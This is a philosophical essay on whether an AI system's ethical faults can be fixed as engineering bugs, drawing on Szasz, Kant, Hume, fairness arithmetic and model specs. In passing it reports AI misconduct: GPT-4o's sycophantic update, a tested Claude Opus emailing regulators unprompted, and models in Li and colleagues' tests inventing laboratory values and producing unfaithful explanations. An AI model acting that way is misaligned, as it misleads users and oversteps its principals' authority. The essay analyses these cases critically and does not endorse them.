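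It is less clear whose reasons count. The camera burns its own user and benefits nobody, whereas the lender uses the agent and makes money from the steering. If only the lender's reasons count, the steering may not be a misfunction. Floridi and colleagues do not address this directly, but they discuss pollution from cars, which harms many people besides the driver. They don't call it a misfunction while petrol cars have no practical alternative, but they think people may come to see it as one when clean cars are widely available at a similar cost. So harm to others apparently can count, and a reason not to harm others is an ethical reason. On this reading, their account of malfunction already allows for ethical norms.

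However, the same philosophers think that software cannot dysfunction, and that it misfunctions only in a loose sense. One camera may be worse than others of the same model because a part is worn, but every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so no copy can be worse than the others unless there is a hardware problem. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them, Floridi and colleagues hold that each copy works perfectly as an adding program and that the error is the designer's. They take the same view of a 2008 update to the online game EVE Online, which left thousands of computers unable to restart because it used the same file name as a file that Windows needs to start up. Every copy of the update had this flaw, so none was worse than the others.

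If Floridi and colleagues are right, software never malfunctions, and its faults are faults of design. That sounds rather like Szasz's argument that minds cannot literally be sick, but Floridi and colleagues do not conclude that engineers are using the wrong remedy. They write that when someone discovers an undesirable side effect, developers usually fix the program, add the case to its requirements, and write a test for it. One can therefore deny that software ever malfunctions and still expect debugging to work.

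de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument that all software trouble comes from hardware or design errors. They think it rests on two false presuppositions. One is *complete control*, the idea that a software engineer fully determines what the machine will do. They reply that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. The other is *self-containedness*, the idea that a program is a complete unit in itself. In current practice, many people and processes help to create software and to run it, and its performance can get worse without any hardware failure or design error. In a short summary under the same title, de Haas (2025) adds that questions about what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it generally have no single clear answer.

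This criticism seems right, and it applies more strongly to the lender's agent than to a conventional program. One company trained the underlying model, probably on text from millions of writers, and the lender wrote the instructions and connected the model to its loan software. The steering may appear only when a cheerful sales tone in the instructions combines with a habit the model learned from advertisements. The claim that this is a design error would be hard to refute, but it would not identify which part of the design to change.

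### Why learned systems fit badly

Accounts of software error assume that somebody could say what the program should do with a given input. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, point out that developers often use machine learning because nobody can say this. Their main example is a system that writes captions for photographs. Its developers had many examples of good captions but no rule for what makes a caption good. People judged the results and could disagree.

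Kästner and colleagues contrast machine learning with software for computing taxes. A tax return is right or wrong, and a program that got 98% of returns right would be unacceptable. With machine learning, developers expect some wrong answers. They may be delighted with 30% accuracy on a very hard problem and only moderately pleased with 99% on an easier one. A single wrong output is therefore not a bug in the traditional sense, so developers ask whether the model is good enough for its purpose.

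By that standard, an agent that reads 998 dates in 1,000 correctly might have no bug, although the lender would still take money from two customers' accounts a month early. Someone has to decide how many such errors are acceptable, and that decision is partly ethical, even though each misreading breaks a plainly technical norm. The lender could avoid that decision by having ordinary code convert the dates, which could be held to the tax-return standard, but it has no such code for deciding which loan to recommend to a confused person.

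Learned systems are also harder to repair because correcting one component can make the overall output worse. In the captioning system, one component listed the objects in a picture, a second wrote possible sentences, and a third chose among them. For one photograph it produced "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", though the picture contained no computer. When researchers corrected the list of objects, the system produced a worse caption, which described a person wearing glasses and holding the teddy bear. In tax software, correcting one component may expose another bug, but it should never make the whole less correct.

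The contrast with ordinary software is one of degree, as Kästner and colleagues acknowledge. Most real specifications are informal or incomplete, and many systems have none in writing, but engineers can usually supply one when a dispute arises. They can do a little of this for learned systems too, because some requirements apply to a model's behaviour as a whole. Kästner and colleagues give fairness as an example of a requirement that developers can even state formally.

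### The engineer's first reply

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers on testing, defines a machine-learning bug as any imperfection that causes a discordance between "the existing and the required conditions". The imperfection may lie in the training data as well as in the code, and the required conditions include privacy and fairness as well as correctness and speed. This definition gives the engineer a fairly simple answer to the mismatch argument. If the lender requires its agent to offer confused customers the same loans as everyone else, the steering is a bug and removing it is debugging.

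Engineers can test for such a bug without knowing the right answer in each case. Testers of learned systems often have no independent source of correct outputs to compare with the model's, a difficulty they call the oracle problem. One way around it is to check how outputs relate to each other. The lender's testers could write pairs of conversations in which two customers have the same income, debts and needs, but one asks sharp questions and the other seems lost. Without knowing which loan is best, they could check whether seeming lost changes the offer. Zhang and colleagues mention a tool called Themis, which looks for discrimination of this general kind. In the datasets its developers examined, it found discrimination by gender, marital status or race affecting up to 77.2% of individuals.

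According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buda and Primiero argued in 2024 that the traditional account of software correctness leaves out users, sellers and policymakers, who all help determine what counts as correct use. Privacy and copyright laws, for example, restrict what developers may build, whatever the original specification allowed. On this account, a regulator who objects to the steering helps set the standard, so the lender cannot dismiss the objection as irrelevant to whether its software is correct.

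The critic now has to say whether a written fairness requirement sets a technical norm. If it does, the steering becomes a technical fault once the lender adopts the requirement, and the norm premise is false from then on. If fairness remains an ethical norm even in a requirements document, then engineers routinely work to correct departures from ethical norms, and the remedy premise is false. The critic could insist that such work is not engineering, but, as with Szasz's use of "medical action", that would not settle whether the work succeeds.

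However, the reply shows only what engineers aim at, and an engineer can aim at fairness and miss. It also takes the requirement for granted. Suppose the lender required its agent to sell as many 24% loans as possible. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, an agent that patiently explained the 9% loan to a confused customer would then have a bug, and engineers could remove it with the same tools. A bug in this sense is a mismatch with what somebody required, whether or not the requirement was a good one.

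It is also not always obvious what to require. Zhang and colleagues found many definitions of fairness in the research literature and no firm consensus, which raises doubt about whether developers can specify an ethical norm at all. But a norm does not fall outside the engineer's job merely because it is ethical.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew because it flattered users, shows how these distinctions work in practice.

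OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains the flattery as a side effect of qualities the company had wanted, such as being useful and supportive. A passage that users reposted on OpenAI's forum under the same title (2025) adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and so got replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Calling a reply disingenuous is a complaint about its honesty. OpenAI's second account, published on 2 May, adds that the model had urged users towards impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions, and mentions concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. These are complaints about how one ought to treat people, especially people who are upset.

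So the model broke ethical norms of honesty and care. Whether it also broke a technical norm depends on which of OpenAI's standards is applied. It met the measured targets that OpenAI used to decide on the launch. But OpenAI's first account describes honesty as a principle in its Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI therefore already required honesty on paper, and its tests failed to detect the departure. In Fresco and Primiero's terms, the flattery looks like a failure, because the trained model did not meet a requirement set at a higher level. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called it "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage. The label seems a fair description, even if a company could also use it as an excuse.

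A measured target, such as the thumbs-up ratings, can diverge from an ethical norm. Someone in a family quarrel may give a model a thumbs-up for telling him he is completely right. The model then scores well by doing what people later objected to. The lender's agent does something similar when it meets its sales targets by steering.

OpenAI also described part of the problem as a matter of taste. In its first account, it wrote that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality cannot suit them all. That is true of tone, since some people like warmth and others find it tiresome, but it is a poor answer to the complaint about honesty. If a user chose a flattering personality and then asked whether a bad business plan was sound, a model that praised the plan would still be misleading them. Here the language of product preferences can make a moral question harder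 to see, which is the risk of technical language described in the weak reading of Szasz's argument.

Besides restoring the earlier version, OpenAI said it would refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and build more guardrails for honesty. All of these are engineering fixes. Restoring the old version, however, did not require anyone to decide how much flattery is acceptable, because it returned the model to a level that users had been tolerating. OpenAI says the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", which suggests that the earlier version also flattered people somewhat.

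The changes to the release process also bear on the remedy premise. In its first account, OpenAI promised to let more users try a model and comment on it before launch. In its second, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that it should test for behaviour and personality problems as it would for any safety risk. If OpenAI treats personality as a safety matter, a remark like the expert testers' that the model felt slightly off should carry more weight next time, even if no automated test supports it. Engineers would then decide whether their product works partly on the basis of a judgement about how it treats people.

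### Diagnosing machines

Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) took the opposite approach to Szasz. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, they proposed modelling harmful AI behaviour as psychological disorder. They argued that advanced systems would become too complex for engineers to analyse directly, so researchers could benefit from the methods that psychologists and psychiatrists use on people. For treatment, they suggested retraining an agent in controlled situations, which they compared to behavioural therapy, and manipulating its reward signals, which they compared to medication.

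The proposal repeats the first step that Szasz objected to. Behzadan and colleagues say that an AI system whose values conflict with ours will typically behave in ways that harm itself, its environment or society, and that such behaviour "falls well within the definition of psychological disorders". They list deviance from the norm and danger to society among the marks of disorder. A machine with no other fault could therefore qualify as disordered because of how it treats people. But their treatments are ordinary engineering fixes with new names, and calling retraining "therapy" is no reason to expect it to work better or worse.

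*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) offers a much fuller scheme, listing 32 AI dysfunctions in seven domains in the style of a psychiatric manual. "Synthetic Confabulation" is its term for hallucination, when a model makes up plausible falsehoods. "Parasitic Hyperempathy" means putting a user's emotional comfort ahead of factual accuracy, which is close to what the GPT-4o update did. The most extreme dysfunction is "Übermenschal Ascendancy", in which an AI discards human constraints as obsolete.

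Watson and Hessami's scheme of disorders needs a standard of health, which they call "normative machine coherence" and define as reliable, predictable and robust adherence to a system's intended operating parameters, goals and ethical constraints. They define a pathology as a persistent and maladaptive departure from normal or intended operation that seriously impairs function, reliability or alignment. A machine can therefore count as disordered because it departs from an ethical constraint. Szasz likewise observed that psychiatrists who treated hostility or divorce as a symptom were judging patients by an ethical norm.

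Watson and Hessami have a good defence against part of this charge. Szasz thought that psychiatrists had mistaken a metaphor for a disease, but Watson and Hessami say repeatedly that their framework is "analogical, not literal", and that they do not claim machines are conscious or suffer. They also name ethical constraints openly in their definition, while Szasz was attacking value judgements that passed as medical findings.

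Watson and Hessami acknowledge that theirs is an analogy, but they still want it to guide treatment. They propose "therapeutic alignment", which aims for an AI system that has, in some computational sense, internalised its values. The methods include examining a system's internal workings for diagnostic clues and rewarding it for accepting correction. Szasz, who was less critical of psychotherapy than of drugs, might have found this less objectionable than the reward "medication" of 2018. But developers would still carry it out by training and testing, and experiments would have to show whether it works. In the GPT-4o case, a diagnosis of Parasitic Hyperempathy would have been less useful to OpenAI than finding out that user ratings had weakened the main reward signal.

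The individual labels raise a more serious problem than the general definition. "Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome" means that an AI system is so morally vigilant that it stops being useful. The diagnosis sounds like a finding about the machine, but nobody can make it without a view about how much moral caution is right. If a model refused to discuss suicide methods with a novelist, for example, reasonable people could disagree about whether it was being careful or ridiculous.

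Watson and Hessami tested their scheme on 12 colleagues who were familiar with AI. Each read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose the best diagnosis from three options. On average, they picked the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. Two self-described expert raters reached 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and has a maximum of 1. These results are encouraging for such a small study, although random guessing would have matched the most popular answer nearly half the time.

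Some of the incidents look like the simple bugs that Watson and Hessami say a pathology must go beyond. In March 2023, a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Faulty trading code lost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Other incidents raised moral questions, as when the chatbot Grok praised Hitler. The raters' agreement suggests that people can use the labels consistently, but they could also do so for something that is not a disorder. For example, when homosexuality was classified as a disorder, psychiatrists could presumably have agreed very well about which of their patients were homosexual.

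For example, in a test in May 2025, Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, had instructions to act boldly and drafted emails to regulators about a fictitious drug-trial fraud, although no user had asked it to. The raters could call this "Goal-Genesis Delirium" (an AI system invents its own goals), "Personality Inversion" (it produces a malicious twin) or "Subversive Norm Synthesis" (it creates a new ethical system). There are good reasons to be uneasy about an AI system contacting the authorities on its own initiative, including the chance that it has misread the evidence. But people admire some human whistle-blowers, and a rater who thought the model had done the right thing could not give that answer.

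## Whether an ethical norm can be turned into a specification

The engineer's reply to the mismatch argument was that once the lender requires its agent to treat confused customers fairly, the steering is a bug like any other. That reply depends on a requirement that somebody can check. If the requirement only says "Treat customers fairly", two testers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the agent complied, and the lender's ethical dispute would remain unsettled.

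There are at least four reasons to doubt that the lender can do better. Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Values conflict and may have no common measure. Moral concepts may be too subtle for any set of rules to capture, and norms can change after someone has written them down. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) combines several of these reasons into an argument against fixed specifications of human values.

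### What people choose and what they ought to choose

In Book III of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. They will find passions, motives, decisions and thoughts, but no vice until they look inward and notice their own disapproval. Hume then remarks that writers on morals reason for a while about what *is* the case and suddenly switch to what *ought* to be. Philosophers usually take this to mean that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.

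The data that developers collect are factual in this sense, since they record which of two answers a rater picked. Spizzirri points out that the choice might express a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and that the record looks the same in every case. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two candidate answers both politely ask what this means. The rater preferred the longer one, and gave a written explanation that was about tone. The shorter answer had asked the user to rephrase the question in English, which seemed dismissive. From the choice alone, one might guess that the rater likes detail.

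Asking raters for their reasons helps developers find out what the raters meant, but it does not close Hume's gap, because a rater can explain a choice clearly and still be wrong. Someone rating the lender's conversations might prefer the pitch for the 24% loan and sincerely say that a good salesperson closes the deal.

However, Hume's point is about logical inference, and a learner can acquire a norm without inferring it from anything. Children learn not to mock a classmate's stammer from example, praise and occasional scolding, though hardly any could give a valid argument for the rule. A model trained on conversations in which staff patiently explain both loans might learn a norm in the same way. Hume himself compared vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which he took to be perceptions in the mind, and thought this discovery had "little or no influence on practice". Similarly, engineers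 can train a program to separate red apples from green ones without settling what colour is.

The "ought" comes from the lender's decision that its agent should behave as the examples show. Spizzirri considers a similar proposal, in which developers assume a moral framework and use data only to fill in the details. He replies that this only moves the gap, since choosing the framework is itself a normative commitment. That seems right, but the case of the misread dates also involves a normative commitment, since the lender had to decide that repayments should follow payday.

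Hume's gap therefore does not separate the two faults. It does undermine developers who might be tempted to defend a version of a model by saying that users preferred it. That preference is a fact, and someone still has to explain why it should count. In the case of GPT-4o's flattery, it probably should have counted for less.

### Values that conflict

In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Isaiah Berlin imagines two people who disagree about honesty. One believes in always telling the truth, and the other thinks the truth can sometimes be too painful and destructive. They can discuss it and look for common ground, but may never reconcile their aims. Berlin adds that such values can clash within one person, and that this does not mean some of them are true and others false.

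Spizzirri concludes that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Suppose a customer asks the lender's agent whether she was foolish to take the 24% loan. The agent could reply frankly or gently, and neither reply seems better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to the gentle reply, such as adding a useful phone number, would make it better than the frank one. Many people would still feel torn between them. If they are right to, no pair of numbers can represent how the two replies compare.

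A developer who cannot discover a ranking is in much the same position as if there were none. This holds even if these people are only unsure of a ranking that does exist, as they may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Berlin's account of value pluralism contains many ambiguities.

A specification can use a partial ordering, though, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The frank reply and the gentle one are both better than a third reply that lies about the interest rate, so the lender can forbid the lie and permit either of the others. Ordinary specifications often leave options unranked too. For example, software that must collect each repayment within three days after payday may collect it on any of those days.

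Spizzirri objects that the agent must eventually say something, and that choosing what to say requires a hidden weighting of frankness against gentleness, an arbitrary choice, or a human decision in every case, which would be impractical at scale. An arbitrary choice seems less troubling than he suggests when all the remaining options are acceptable. It becomes a problem when the same choice comes up thousands of times and always disadvantages the same people.

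People usually handle conflicts like that with a procedure, such as a vote, a court or a regulator, and developers can do the same. Bell and colleagues describe an earlier project in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model. Their own method groups people's statements about AI in a way meant to preserve minority views. By contrast, a reward based on majority preference would favour frankness with every customer if two out of three raters liked it.

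No procedure for choosing between conflicting values can prove that the chosen value mattered more. Spizzirri adds that people's views about how to resolve such conflicts are themselves values, and just as open to dispute. This is true, but people often accept a procedure even when they dislike its result, as most voters do when they lose an election. Deciding who takes part when not everyone can is a harder problem.

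### A conflict between two kinds of fairness

Fairness is an example where the conflict can be calculated exactly. Suppose the lender also uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to flag applicants it predicts will default. Two groups of 1,000 people apply. The base rate, the share who would actually default, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

The classifier performs equally well in both groups by two common measures. Its precision (the share of flagged people who would default) and its recall (the share of defaulters it flags) are both 0.8.

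| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Good payers wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (0.8) | 160 of 200 (0.8) |
| Recall | 400 of 500 (0.8) | 160 of 200 (0.8) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but someone who would repay is four times as likely to be flagged by mistake in group A as in the other group.

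The lender cannot fix this by tidying up the program. A precision of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four correct ones, so group A's 400 correct flags bring 100 wrong ones and group B's 160 bring 40. Group A has only 500 good payers to share its wrong flags, whereas group B has 800. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship, in which *p* is the base rate:

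false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must be proportional to *p* / (1 − *p*), which is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The rates can be equal only if precision is 1. That would require either perfect prediction or a classifier that missed some defaulters but never flagged a good payer, and a real lender is very unlikely to have either.

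The lender can equalise some of these measures by giving up others. It could let the false positive rate in group B rise to 20% and keep recall at 0.8. It would then flag 160 good payers alongside 160 defaulters, so only half its flags in that group would be correct. Or it could keep precision at 0.8 and cut the false positive rate in group A to 5%, but would then catch only 100 of that group's 500 defaulters.

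This conflict was behind a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed the data, from Broward County in Florida, and found that both claims held up. In that data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given those rates and equal precision, the formula would put the false positive rate for black defendants at about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, even if COMPAS had caught the same share of reoffenders in each group.

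Mathematics does not determine which kind of fairness to give up. A loan officer may want a flag to mean the same thing for every group, which is a reason to equalise precision. An applicant who would repay may care more that such applicants face the same risk of wrongful refusal in either group, which is a reason to equalise false positives. The choice also depends on what happens to flagged applicants. If they get free debt advice instead of a refusal, overlooking someone may be worse than flagging them wrongly. Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Some people would judge the fairness of the whole lending system rather than that of the classifier.

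Still, either definition can serve as a technical norm, since anyone with the data can check it. The calculation shows that whoever specifies fairness has to decide which people will bear the classifier's mistakes, not that fairness is impossible to specify.

### Norms that no rule captures

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of rules can capture a mature moral outlook. His main example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but a rule to spare people's feelings would sometimes give the wrong answer, for instance when somebody else has a right that matters more. Being kind in the right way requires noticing that right too, and there is no limit to what else might matter.

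McDowell agrees with Aristotle that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However subtle the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them, even though they haven't changed their mind. He also thinks that nobody can rank moral concerns in advance. Someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend has seen that the friend's trouble is what matters that evening, though on another occasion something else might matter more.

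The lender would soon run into this problem. One test compares how its agent treats customers who differ only in how confused they seem, and the agent could pass by pushing every customer towards the 24% loan. If the lender adds a rule that the agent must mention the cheapest suitable loan, the agent could mention it briefly and then praise the 24% loan at length.

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that every rule is open to unwelcome readings like these, because no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. Their example is the "flying wedge" in American football, in which a whole team linked arms in a V shape in front of the ball carrier and charged. It was legal and very effective, but dangerous and dull to watch. The sport banned it to protect skill and flair, which the rules had never mentioned.

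Technical norms partly share this problem. McDowell borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone told to keep adding 2 gets as far as 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. No finite run of correct answers rules this out. McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that people won't do this, but that our confidence rests on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. Arithmetic differs from ethics in that one can at least state the rule.

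How far McDowell's conclusion applies depends on what a rule is meant to do. He wants virtue to produce the right action every time. A weaker rule, such as "the fact that an answer would mislead a customer always counts against it", could hold without exception because it leaves open what might outweigh that fact. For the same reason, a tester could not always use it to decide whether an answer passes.

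McDowell's argument counts more against hand-written rules than against models that learn from cases. He notes that a pupil who is told or shown what to do in a few cases, with some talk about why, can then handle new ones without learning a universal principle. Fine-tuning on examples resembles this kind of teaching more than conventional programming does.

A model resembles McDowell's pupil only up to a point. McDowell attributes the pupil's success to common human nature and shared forms of life, and a model has not grown up among people, though it has read an enormous amount of what they have written. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, add that the world contains a potentially infinite number of situations and no training set can include all the rare ones. This is a good reason not to expect a guarantee. But many human pupils cope with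 situations their teachers never covered, and experiments are needed to find out whether models do too.

If learning from cases works, it does more to help the engineers fix the steering than to support their original reply. A specification has to be a statement, and nobody here has a complete statement of what fairness requires. The lender has a few hundred conversations that people have judged, and some people who can judge the next one. Its engineers might use these to train the steering away without ever turning fairness into a technical norm. The transfer premise would then be false, but the norm premise could still be true, because the steering would still be a fault only by an ethical norm.

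### Testing models on moral dilemmas

LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that it is a category mistake to use a collection of judged moral dilemmas as a benchmark, which is a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers.

LaCroix mainly criticizes how researchers have used the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Its creators had collected nearly 40 million responses by the time they published their results. Some of the creators then proposed automating such decisions by aggregating people's opinions. A developer could similarly score a car's software by how often it agrees with the majority.

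LaCroix replies that dilemmas have no right answer by design. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people would divert it, but most would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it, although both acts kill one person to save five. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem, was interested in the ethics of abortion and chose trolleys partly because people have fewer settled opinions about them. Philosophers compare such cases to find out which features affect people's intuitions. The results explain a given set of intuitions without showing that those intuitions are correct, so they can't be used as an answer key.

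LaCroix uses "category mistake" more convincingly than most, because he identifies the silly conclusion that the mistake leads to. A company could announce that its car is 85% ethical when it has measured only how often the car's choices match those of the people who played a game.

The charge applies less clearly to cases where nearly everyone agrees. An agent that invents laboratory values to get patients into a clinical trial, as one model did in Li and colleagues' tests, does not face a dilemma. A benchmark made of such cases would not contain deliberately unanswerable questions meant to be scored like exam questions. LaCroix also concedes that if philosophers had established that one moral theory was correct, developers could use even dilemmas for validation. The objection therefore depends on the lack of a settled answer, not on the subject being ethics.

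LaCroix and Luccioni raise a broader objection that does cover the easy cases. They argue that a benchmark needs a ground truth, and that researchers who build one for ethics assume that moral facts exist and that we can know them. Philosophers disagree about both assumptions. But a test can also use a standard that people have merely adopted, as spelling tests do. LaCroix allows that someone who denies moral facts could treat social acceptability as the best available measure. The complaint is that researchers present it as something more. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values and saying whose they are.

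The lender could follow this advice by reporting that its agent's answers match what 95% of its raters considered acceptable. That would be useful, but large majorities have been wrong about moral questions, as with slavery. Such a test also measures only what a model says about a case, and the models in Li and colleagues' study often condemned their own conduct after the fact. A high score would therefore not show that the agent had stopped steering anyone.

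### Norms that change

Even a good specification can go out of date. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in values as one of four reasons why no autonomous robot will ever be fully aligned with them. The natural answer is to revise the specification, as football's rule-makers did after the flying wedge. The lender would also revise a technical norm if it opened a branch in a country where people write the month first.

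van Lier and colleagues make revision part of their standard. They compare the task to designing a playground, where nobody can prevent every fall but the designer can keep the drops short and the ground soft. The risk of harm that remains after developers have taken precautions is acceptable, in their view, only if it is limited and justified and people can reassess it later. One difficulty is that a company can also revise a norm for its own convenience. If the lender redefined "fair" to mean whatever its agent currently does, the steering would vanish from its reports, and it would take an ethical judgement to say what was wrong with the new definition.

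Spizzirri thinks the problem of change is deeper than this. He argues that a fixed account of human values will fail to fit situations that the AI system itself creates. His argument extends the frame problem, a question researchers raised in 1969 about how a reasoning system can work out what an action changes and what it doesn't.

One of his examples is transparency. Developers train a system to explain its reasoning clearly, and it later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and the original requirement does not distinguish the two because nobody had needed to. Another example is consent. An assistant must get a user's approval before taking important actions, but over time users come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. He argues that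 more data of the old kind would not help in either case, because people would still be answering in the old terms.

### The specification trap

Spizzirri accepts that researchers have partial workarounds for the is–ought gap, for plural values and for the extended frame problem. He thinks that the workarounds undermine one another, and calls this combination the specification trap:

| Workaround | Problem it is for | What undermines it |
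|---|---|---|
| Gather richer data about people's choices | Choices do not settle what people ought to choose | The data reflect conflicting values, so no stable norm emerges |
| Keep several objectives instead of one | Values have no common measure | The objectives change their meaning as the system changes the world |
| Go on gathering data | Earlier data become outdated | People express their new choices in old concepts |

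He adds that a developer with several objectives still has to decide their relative importance, and that no amount of data about people's choices can determine this.

Conflicting data seem to me the least serious of these difficulties.

A developer can record where raters agree and disagree, and specify only what they agree on. The other difficulties arise only when concepts shift and nobody updates the specification.

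Spizzirri largely accepts this. On his account, a specification becomes a trap when it stops updating from the process it governs. He says explicitly that he is not arguing against specification as such. He thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded, task-specific systems that people monitor from outside. The lender's agent is probably one of these. He worries about autonomous systems whose abilities outgrow any fixed specification. Even for those, he claims only that the known workarounds fail, and he does not rule out that others could succeed.

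But he thinks regular retraining is not enough because it "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". He also thinks continuously adjusting the weights is not enough if the objective stays fixed. He calls a system closed when its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret values are both fixed. An open system would revise both through continuing contact with people and with the consequences of its own actions.

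Developers could probably do the revising. Once people notice that a clear explanation can be unfaithful, they can rewrite the requirement to include faithfulness, which changes the concept and not just the data. Laws also stay the same between amendments, yet they govern changing conduct. The revision only has to come before too much harm has occurred. Spizzirri agrees that frequent updates can keep the gap tolerable, but predicts that more capable systems will exploit it faster than developers can close it. He calls this an empirical wager, and says that a closed system that stayed aligned as it became more capable and autonomous would refute him.

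Under Spizzirri's alternative, a system that develops its own values might drift away from ours, or someone might manipulate it. The people watching for this would need a standard to judge the system by, and that standard could also become fixed. Spizzirri concedes that the strongest objection to his paper is that "open specification" is only a placeholder for a solution. As it stands, his argument gives developers a good reason not to treat any specification of values as final, but no reason to think that a revised specification can't correct the system's behaviour.

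### Constitutions and model specs

Some developers now write a constitution or model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave and why. In one training method, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the document's principles, then trains on the rewritten versions.

Spizzirri objects that a constitution with the principles "be helpful" and "be harmless" states a conflict without resolving it. The model has to learn some way of balancing the two during training, and even its designers may be unable to see what it has learned. This is a fair criticism of a bare list of principles, but it applies less to a document that explains them.

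Suppose the lender's document says, "Tell customers about the cheapest suitable loan, because confused customers cannot easily protect themselves." The reason counts against burying the 9% loan in one dull sentence, although the rule alone permits it. The reason also helps with some cases the rule does not mention, such as a confused customer who is about to buy unnecessary insurance. In McDowell's terms, it is part of the talk that helps a pupil go on to new cases. Some doubt remains because the model has to interpret the reason too, as Badea and Artus would point out. But there are fewer ways to misread a rule and its purpose together than the rule alone.

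Reasons can also improve the document itself. Bell and colleagues compared two ways of deriving a constitution from what people say they want. One inferred principles only from which answers raters preferred. The other also used the raters' written reasons, along with general statements about how AI should behave. The researchers included the general statements because raters seldom mention principles that a model already follows, or dangers that rarely come up in ordinary conversations. Survey participants strongly preferred the second constitution and considered it more morally grounded, coherent and pluralistic. This is some evidence that people would accept such a document, though by Hume's argument their preference does not show that its principles are right.

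Only part of such a document is a specification in the strict sense. A program can check a rule like "never change a patient's laboratory results" by comparing the records before and after, but for "be patient with people who seem lost", somebody has to read the conversations and judge, or train a model to imitate people who have. Relying on judgement lets the lender include norms that it could not reduce to rules, but it then depends on its judges and on its own willingness to listen to them. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers had doubts about it.

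## Changing a system by causes and correcting it by reasons

Suppose the lender finds good judges and retrains its agent on their verdicts, and the agent stops steering confused customers towards expensive loans. A critic can still say that nobody has corrected the agent, because ethical norms are for agents who can see why they ought to act in a certain way and then act for that reason. If a human salesman steers customers this way, a colleague can tell him that it is unfair, and he may see the point and stop. The engineers instead adjusted the agent's weights until its output changed.

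With this distinction, a critic can defend the transfer premise better than Szasz did. The critic can accept that retraining changes an AI's conduct, just as a sedative may calm a hostile man, and still deny that causing this change amounts to correcting a wrong.

### Conforming to a norm, following it and accepting it

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everybody the same fixed price, so that inexperienced customers, even children, are not overcharged. Kant points out that the shopkeeper may do this only because honesty is good for business, in which case he acts in line with duty but not from duty.

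A vending machine also charges a child the usual price, but it has no rule about fairness that it could apply to anything else. Kant's shopkeeper has a rule that he applies to new goods and new customers, and he corrects himself if he gives the wrong change. Another shopkeeper might keep the same rule because she thinks it wrong to take advantage of a child. The machine conforms to the norm, Kant's shopkeeper follows it as a guide, and the other shopkeeper accepts it for a moral reason.

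On an ordinary day all the shopkeepers charge the same, so an inspector who looks only at prices cannot tell them apart. The difference appears when a child comes in alone the day before the family leaves town, because Kant's shopkeeper then has nothing to lose by cheating.

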